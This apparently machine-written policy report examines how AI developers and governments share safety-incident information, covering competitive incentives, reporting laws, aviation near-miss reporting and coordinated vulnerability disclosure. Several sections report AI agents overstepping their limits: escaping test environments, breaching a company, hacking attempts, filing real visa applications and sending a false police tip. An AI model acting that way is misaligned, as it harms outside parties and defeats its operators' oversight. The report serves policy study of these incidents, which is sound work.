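Some of the risks are legal. A written warning to a competitor records what the sender knew and when, which could hurt the sender in a later lawsuit. Once warned, the recipient can no longer claim ignorance if it fails to act. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, and a report about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may reveal what its developer plans to sell. Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Uncertainty alone can lower T, because a lawyer who does not know whether an exchange is legal has good reason to delay it.

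A duty to report incidents to the government can have the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share privately if sharing can trigger such a duty. It recommends private channels for near-misses and other events too minor for a formal report. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. But the concern is plausible, since a regulator could use what an engineer tells a competitor about a near-miss as evidence that the event was more serious.

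Competition gives companies a more direct reason for silence. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn point out in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) that a company has a reason not to help prevent a break-in at a rival if its own profits would rise as a result of the break-in. An AI developer that has fixed a flaw might win customers from one that has not. But a serious accident at one developer could bring new restrictions on all of them, which would give each an interest in its rivals' safety.

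Companies may also hold back information to protect others. An attacker could use any report detailed enough for a security team to reproduce an attack. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools and resources only through private channels because publishing them would be too dangerous. Unlike embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, this danger would remain even if every company wanted the others to be safe.

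The Forum and its director also warn against sharing too much, because security teams that receive many reports without context may miss the few that matter. The Forum gives this as one reason for its narrow categories, along with the need to bring together the people who can fix the problems.

### Free riding on other companies' reports

Economists studied these incentives when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about computer break-ins. Gordon and colleagues modelled two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. When they share what they learn, part of each company's spending also protects the other.

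Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million on security without sharing, and half of each company's spending also protects the other once they share. If a dollar of shared protection is as good as a dollar of their own, each can keep the same level of security by spending about $6.7 million, because the other's spending adds about $3.3 million of protection. In the general model, sharing always lowers spending, but security can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how well one company's work substitutes for the other's.

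Neither company counts the benefit to the other when it decides how much to spend or share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without further incentives, each will try to free ride by taking the other's information and withholding its own.

Suppose two developers each find one flaw a year. Hearing about the other's flaw saves a company $5 million, and reporting its own costs it $1 million in legal review and risk. If both share, each gains $4 million a year. But whatever the other does that year, a company saves $1 million by keeping quiet, so both may keep quiet and gain nothing. A lasting relationship between them can prevent this in some cases.

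Now suppose that each year there is a 90% chance that the exchange will continue for another year. Future exchanges are then worth an expected $36 million to each company. If the other company would end the exchange once it discovered a withheld report, withholding one to save $1 million loses money on average whenever the chance of discovery is more than one in 36. But if a report would cost its sender $50 million, perhaps because it would lead to lawsuits, the sender is better off withholding it even if the other company is certain to find out.

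Companies in an agreement like the Forum's could therefore keep sharing reports of routine jailbreaks while withholding the most damaging ones. An average T for the whole group would hide this, because it would mostly reflect the routine reports. Withholding is also hard to detect, since a company seldom knows what its rival has found. Gordon and colleagues expected organisations for sharing security information to have trouble verifying that members tell the truth, as trade associations do.

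### When sharing pays

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached more hopeful conclusions in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modelled two competitors that first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. In their model, when one company shares more, the other responds by sharing more. The benefits of sharing are greater for larger companies and for companies whose products are close substitutes. Large AI developers that sell similar models seem to fit this description well.

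The two models differ mainly in what a company gains from sharing. Gordon and colleagues looked at the cost of break-ins, while Gal-Or and Ghose added the reaction of customers, who buy more from the whole industry when they see its security improve. The Forum's confidentiality weakens this incentive. Customers can see that a company is a member and may notice that its models have become safer, but cannot see whether it contributed any reports. A company can therefore gain much of the reputational benefit by joining, even if it shares few reports.

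In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies gain from sharing partly at their customers' expense, because sharing softens price competition. When companies join one after the other, the first commits to a level of sharing and investment, and the tacit collusion that follows raises both companies' profits. Antitrust authorities therefore have a reason to watch even an exchange that improves security, which makes companies' caution about antitrust law easier to understand.

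Sharing may also discourage attackers. Fisher (2003) reported on a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. An attacker can use each technique fewer times if victims warn each other. The researchers thought, however, that many of the benefits would take time to appear. The argument applies to people who trade jailbreaks, but not to mistakes in a developer's own test set-up, which involve no attacker.

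### Sharing centres in other industries

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, are a longer-running attempt at the same kind of exchange. The US government encouraged industries such as banking, energy and telecommunications to create them, and in January 2001, 19 technology companies announced one for information technology. This centre collects reports from its members and sends every member a combined overview of current flaws, threats and incidents. It is a hub that both receives and sends information, so one member's report can reach all the others in two steps.

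Gordon and colleagues criticised the government for promoting ISACs without giving companies an incentive to contribute. Their paper and Gal-Or and Ghose's make theoretical predictions about ISACs but do not measure how much members shared or how many break-ins this prevented. ISACs were still operating in 2026, when Meserole told the subcommittee that AI developers' channels complemented the ISACs' work. Their survival suggests that members find them useful, but companies may stay for the information they receive while keeping their own worst incidents private.

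A hub that leaks information can lose the companies that share with it. CERT, a similar organisation sponsored by government, collected reports of security flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused it of passing information about flaws to third parties, including potential competitors, and stopped working with it. In another case that Gal-Or and Ghose describe, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

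The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 32% with 39. A company that would tell five rivals about a flaw might therefore refuse to tell 39. In the epidemic model, adding links always helps an infection spread, because T stays the same. But if adding members makes everyone more cautious, a larger group could spread sensitive reports less well than a small one.

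### Withholding an attack on cryptography

In December 2026, two of the Forum's members, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

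The two companies released a warning without describing the attacks. They supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses. An organisation can follow that advice without knowing how the attacks work. In the model's terms, the companies broadcast the warning to everyone and set T close to zero for the attack details.

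The case for withholding the methods is strong because nobody can repair the weaknesses quickly. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the cryptography wherever it is used. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, yet they don't expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems until the first half of 2027, though critical systems should be done sooner. Publishing a method now would give attackers months to use it against organisations that are slower to change.

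Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and without the dates, nobody outside can judge how quickly the companies reported them. It is also unclear how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that others could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They did not say whether they had told the Forum's other four members.

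Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography has become strong through decades of open study and attempted attacks, and because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

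Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of continuing their research. Her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If others are likely to make the same discovery, withholding it gives defenders time but does not remove the danger, and that time is wasted unless they hear the warning and act on it.

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published another discovery, a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, which is one of the main foundations of the post-quantum systems. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system now in use. Within a week, the same company published one attack and kept another secret, and the most obvious difference between them is how much harm publication could do. A model that gives each company a fixed probability of passing on a report, regardless of its content,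 cannot describe this behavior.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could change the incentives to share. OpenAI confirmed the plan in mid-September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

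Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the planned body's standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The plan follows the example of FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

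A reporting standard could supply the incentive that Gordon and colleagues found missing. If members had to report certain incidents and auditors checked that they did, withholding reports would be riskier, and honest companies would have less reason to fear that their rivals were keeping quiet. The incentive depends on penalties, but no one has set out what powers the body enforcing the standard would have. A company that would lose $50 million by reporting an incident would need to expect a penalty of similar size for hiding it.

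The effect on sharing would also depend on whether the body kept the reports to itself or forwarded them to all its members. If it forwarded them, it would work more like an ISAC, but at first it would connect three companies that the Forum already connects. Meta may not join them, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a different industry group, is much larger, with more than 120 members by August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). It could reach many companies that the Forum does not, but only if its members were willing to tell more than a hundred others about their failures.

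## Reports to governments and whether they come back out

Private sharing is unreliable because companies can choose not to share. A legal duty to report removes that choice, but only between a company and a government office. Other developers learn of the problem only if the office tells them. Suppose twelve developers must report to one office. If a developer files a report with probability p, and the office forwards it to each of the other eleven with probability q, an average of 11pq developers receive it. If p and q are both 0.5, the average is about 2.8. Strict enforcement could raise p to 1 and double the average, but if the office forwards nothing, the average is zero however well companies comply. By the formula for one-way links, an office with many incoming links and no outgoing ones does not lower the threshold.

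In December 2026, reporting duties were in force in California, the European Union and China, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

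- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

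A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The first trigger would not apply to a theft of model weights in which nobody was hurt. California officials said that the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

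If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force. The most urgent reports may therefore go first to an office that has no other dealings with AI developers.

The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include other developers or the businesses that use the models. The reports are also exempt from California's Public Records Act, so outsiders cannot use that law to obtain them.

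From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 did not require it to issue a summary while the break-ins of summer 2026 were becoming known. A yearly summary would have been too slow anyway, since four developers disclosed break-ins with a common source within seven weeks. Incidents are also hard to anonymise when so few companies train models of this size. If an entry contains enough detail to help other developers, they can probably guess whose model was involved.

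Even a full copy of a report might not help other developers much. The state's reporting form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it need not cover what caused the incident or how the developer fixed it.

The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected a report to lead to far more expensive lawsuits.

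New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists essentially the same four reporting triggers as California's. Developers must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote before the final amendments, explains that the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also describes the deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

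The shorter deadline gets reports to the state sooner, but New York's office will not publish its first annual report until 2028. The office's reporting form will cover the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

Both states can also accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative. California may do the same if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to its own, even if that standard does not require reports to California. If both states did this, one federal office could receive most US reports, and how far they spread would depend on what that office passed on.

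### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

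According to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. They then file updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, the information another developer would need to avoid the same failure.

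Signatories must also watch the news, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give customers, users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. This brings each developer more reports, including some from people who would not know which government office to contact.

Here too, the weakness is in what the authority passes on. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office could therefore hold a detailed account of a failure without sharing it with another company that was about to repeat it.

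China's rules mainly target content. Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to promptly remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. Separate rules on deep synthesis, which covers AI-generated images, audio and video, require providers to report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 14 is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. A model that broke out of a test environment without producing unlawful content would not clearly trigger either set of rules.

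The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had gone further by setting up 24-hour points of contact with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber threats.

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | What comes back out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or any appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Optional transfer to other government bodies; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
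| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, then updates and a final report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to share lessons routinely with other developers |
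| China, rules on generative AI and deep synthesis | Providers of these services | Unlawful content or misuse | No fixed number of days ("promptly") | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | No duty in these provisions to warn other developers |

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had taken unintended actions during testing. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to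 the government.

In the other case, Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026).

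Three dates matter in a case like this: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer notified the people affected. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police department in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before Anthropic detected the tip.

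A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, and Anthropic notified the police department within about that time. A 72-hour deadline might have saved several days out of about eleven weeks. To save more, a company has to check more often what its models are doing. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't encourage this, and may even give a company a reason not to look too closely.

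Sometimes someone other than the developer finds the problem. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. Transluce noted similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. A law requiring developers to report their own incidents is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent was responsible.

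Neither the visa forms nor the police tip seems to meet any of California's four triggers, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer. But any company that tests agents on practice websites could learn from the visa case that an agent may go looking for the real site if the practice site fails.

### Washington's response

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in response that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

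The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

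- In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that their operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and nobody outside the company needs to be affected.
- A control near-miss does not become a control incident but poses a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

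"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company can cause both.

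These definitions cover much more than California's triggers do. The visa applications look like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment and submitted forms to a real government office. If it had opened the real form but stopped before submitting anything, that might have been a near-miss. The police tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages, and it is unclear whether sending false information to the police broke an implicit limit. The company would have to judge this itself, and two companies could reasonably disagree.

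The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. The guidance therefore asks companies themselves to spread information beyond the government. It also advises them to set up channels for outside reports of control incidents, like the report Transluce made to the Canadian government.

None of this is binding. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments, but notes that it is voluntary. A broader federal rule, under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, will require companies in critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to CISA, but it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026),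 in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Under CIRCIA, some organisations attacked by AI agents could end up reporting the attacks even when the agents' developer has not noticed them.

The guidance is also the clearest example of a government passing lessons back out. It appeared after a summer of escapes from test environments and advises companies to restrict agents' network access and, where possible, to limit it to a strict list of approved sites. A list containing only the practice site would have prevented the visa applications. The document's marking allows anyone to share it, and the NSA (2026) promoted it to security staff across industry and the defence sector four days after its release.

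Companies can use this advice without knowing which incidents led to it, but it does not replace alerts about specific failures. A testing firm that reads it learns that agents often find and exploit misconfigurations, which it probably already knew, but not that another firm's set-up had a particular error last week. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

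### How many incidents companies should have to report

GovAI judged the existing rules by how the public had learned of the recent incidents. The information had come from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Since several jurisdictions already required incident reports, GovAI concluded that the rules had important gaps. It made seven recommendations:

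1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Make it easier to tell reliably whose agent was involved.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
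7. Require developers to plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two would bring governments more reports, and the next three would make those reports more informative. Only the last directly addresses whether other developers hear about them. If governments adopted only the first five, they would know much more about AI failures, but a developer might still not learn about a reported fault that its own system shares.

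The Frontier Model Forum is wary of broad reporting duties, which it worries could discourage private sharing. In slides for the May 2026 NIST workshop, it argued that governments should define reportable incidents precisely and avoid deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. It also warned against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

The objection to short deadlines is the easiest to answer, because developers can give an early account under the EU's Code and the full analysis later, and California lets them amend their reports. It is harder to write a precise definition that includes near-misses. "Reasonably foreseeable risk" could cover a great many events, and a cautious lawyer might report all of them or find reasons to report none.

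The number of reports could also be large. Johnson writes that many researchers at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments might have occurred over the summer. If an office received an urgent report on each escape and investigated each one separately, it would soon fall behind. But if many escapes came from the same few mistakes, nobody would notice the pattern unless someone collected the minor cases, which is a good argument for a simpler, less threatening way to report them.

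A candid report to a government carries the same legal risk as a warning to a rival, since a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use it against the company, as Hoefer points out. GovAI's safe harbour would address this, though too much protection could excuse serious negligence.

### What aviation does with near-misses

US aviation once faced a similar problem. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the report did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

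The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year recently.

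Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew file reports as individuals. Analysts read each report and remove names and other identifying details. If they find a hazard that needs attention, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. They also publish a monthly newsletter and a searchable public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

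Like the ISACs, NASA is a hub that both receives and sends reports, but neither the pilot nor the airline has to decide whether to tell a competitor. The system also shows that an office can handle far more than a few thousand near-misses a year if it has the staff to read them and doesn't have to investigate most of them fully.

Some of this would be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name hides the pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name would hide it less well. A report of a confusing landing procedure is seldom useful to an attacker, but a detailed account of how an agent escaped might be. The nearest equivalent to an individual report in SB 53 is one from an employee, whom the law protects for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Those reports are also exempt from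 public records requests. The state may pass them to other government bodies, but it only has to produce a yearly anonymised summary of them.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for AI incident reports on 28 October 2026, using aviation as his model. He spoke at a virtual meeting involving 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to identify practical difficulties before considering anything larger.

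Wong also wanted to learn from the businesses and governments that use AI models. He noted that they encounter serious failures and near-misses that they may have no existing duty to report, and that most knowledge about the models' safety comes from the developers. Reports from these users would give authorities information that does not depend on developers noticing their own mistakes.

The scheme would link government offices that currently receive reports separately, so a failure reported in Singapore could reach Brussels or Oslo. Wong said that lessons should not stay within one country or company, but an exchange between governments would share them only between countries. A developer in Norway would benefit only if the Norwegian authorities passed the report on, and the proposal leaves open whether they would.

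## Vulnerability reports and the deployers who need them

Businesses that run AI models seldom hear about flaws from the government offices that collect reports. They depend more on the software industry's system for disclosing security flaws, which is much older than the AI reporting laws.

A flaw spreads through the network of products that depend on the same software package or AI model, but reports of it spread through a network of contacts between people and organisations. A hospital's booking program, for example, may rely on a free software library whose maintainers have never heard of the hospital. If they discover a flaw in the library, the hospital's program has it too, but the report may have no way to reach the hospital.

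### How many products share a flaw

*Inter-Package Dependency Networks in Open-Source Software* maps which packages rely on which in two free operating systems, Debian and FreeBSD. In Debian, 73% of packages need at least one other package to work properly.

AI models depend on one another in a similar way. Developers on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, often build on existing models. They may train a model further (fine-tuning), attach a small trainable module (an adapter), store its weights less precisely to save memory, or merge it with other models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the site's records from February 2026 to link models to the ones they came from.

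| Network | Nodes | Average number of nodes each depends on | Power-law exponent for the number of dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian packages | 19,504 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| FreeBSD packages | 10,222 | 7.3 | 0.62 |
| Hugging Face models | 685,139 | 1.0 | 1.92 |

All three networks have hubs, but a power law describes the two package networks poorly. Their exponents come from the slope of a straight line through a plot with logarithmic scales, which is unreliable because the few very large hubs at the end of the plot tend to flatten the line. An exponent of 1 or less also cannot hold at every degree, since the shares of packages would add up to more than 100%. *Finite-size effects in the dependency networks of free and open-source software* (2009) notes that the power law in a network like Debian's must stop holding at some point. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in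 Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) reports very unequal numbers of links in all seven ecosystems, but leaves a closer study of their network structure to future work.

The fit for Hugging Face is much closer. Among models with at least five direct derivatives, the fitted and observed cumulative shares differ by at most about two percentage points. A log-normal distribution might fit just as well, as Broido and Clauset found for most of the networks they tested. A power law with an exponent below 2 also can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers of derivatives, because the average number per model would then grow without limit, and the actual average is about one.

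Even a perfect power law would not remove the threshold for flaws on Hugging Face. A flaw passes from a model to those built on it, so the formula for one-way links applies. A base model with 10,000 derivatives has no parent model, so it adds nothing to ⟨k_in·k_out⟩. If each derivative has a single parent, ⟨k_in·k_out⟩ cannot exceed ⟨k⟩, and the threshold is at least 1. Merged models have several parents, but the average derivative has only about 1.1 parents.

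How far a flaw spreads therefore depends mostly on where it starts. A flaw in a popular base model can reach thousands of other models in one step, while one in a derivative usually goes no further, because fewer than 5% of derivatives have derivatives of their own. But the most widely used starting point may not be the original model. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) identifies Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions, as the most connected model in a sample of 143 from one Chinese family.

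### From private report to public patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw gives the people who can fix it a head start before telling the public. A typical case goes through these steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and starts work on a fix.
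3. If the flaw affects several vendors, or the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator. One is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until an agreed date. This period is the embargo.
5. The flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, with a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
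6. The vendor releases a patch and a public notice.
7. Users install the patch.

Coordinated disclosure is designed to send vulnerability reports to hubs, such as vendors and coordinators. A vendor can repair every product that contains its code with one patch, and a coordinator has contacts at many vendors. An embargo then requires these hubs to keep the report private until a patch is ready. Targeted vaccination also prevents hubs from spreading an infection, but its aim is to stop the infection permanently.

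Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets time limits for disclosing flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out, if sooner. The previous limit was 90 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If maintainers do not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

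Once a patch is available, the company generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. The delay gives users further downstream time to install the patch, but it helps only those who learn about it.

Maintainers can also receive more reports than they can handle. In terms of the epidemic models, a maintainer with many incoming links can use only some of them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports and, as far as the company knew, patched 12% of the flaws. Some reports were only days old, so the patched share should rise. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

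Some maintainers release a fix without publishing a security advisory, and Anthropic leaves that choice to them. A business that installs every update gets the fix even if it never hears about the flaw, but one that updates only for security reasons may skip it.

Contracts can also stop hubs from sharing reports. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in software. According to Tech Brew, the partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that key information could be shared more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators, most of them outside the programme, had privately pressed for wider sharing. The partners already had links to regulators, so changing the agreements was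 enough to let these reports pass between them.

### Who heard about Heartbleed first

In 2014, much of the web relied on OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet traffic. A flaw in it, known as Heartbleed, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that the flaw initially affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. It also worked out who knew about the flaw before the public announcement on 7 April.

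| Organisation | Date it learned of the flaw | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, which discovered it | 21 March | 17 |
| CloudFlare, which delivers other companies' websites | 31 March | 7 |
| OpenSSL's core team | 1 April | 6 |
| Codenomicon, a security firm that found it independently | 2 April | 5 |
| Finland's National Cyber Security Centre | 3 April | 4 |
| Akamai, which also delivers other companies' websites | 4 April | 3 |
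| Red Hat, SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux | 6 April | Less than 1 |
| Ubuntu, Gentoo, Cisco and Juniper | 7 April | None |

The OpenSSL team, the only group that could fix the library for everyone, heard about the vulnerability 11 days after Google and a day after CloudFlare. Google had patched its own servers on the day of the discovery. The embargo therefore protected a few very large companies first.

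The order in which companies were warned resembles an infection that reaches hubs early and smaller nodes later. But the timeline does not show who told CloudFlare or Akamai, so it is not enough to trace the full chain. Where the sender is known, as when OpenSSL told several makers of operating systems, the sender chose whom to tell. Ubuntu and Cisco had many users, but those links did not get them an early warning.

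OpenSSL's team decided to end the embargo and release the patch when it learned that a second group had found Heartbleed within two weeks of the first. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that attackers had used the flaw before it was announced, but scans for vulnerable servers began within 22 hours of the announcement. They concluded that not notifying major operating system vendors in advance had delayed patching for users. Notifying more vendors, however, would have raised the risk of a leak.

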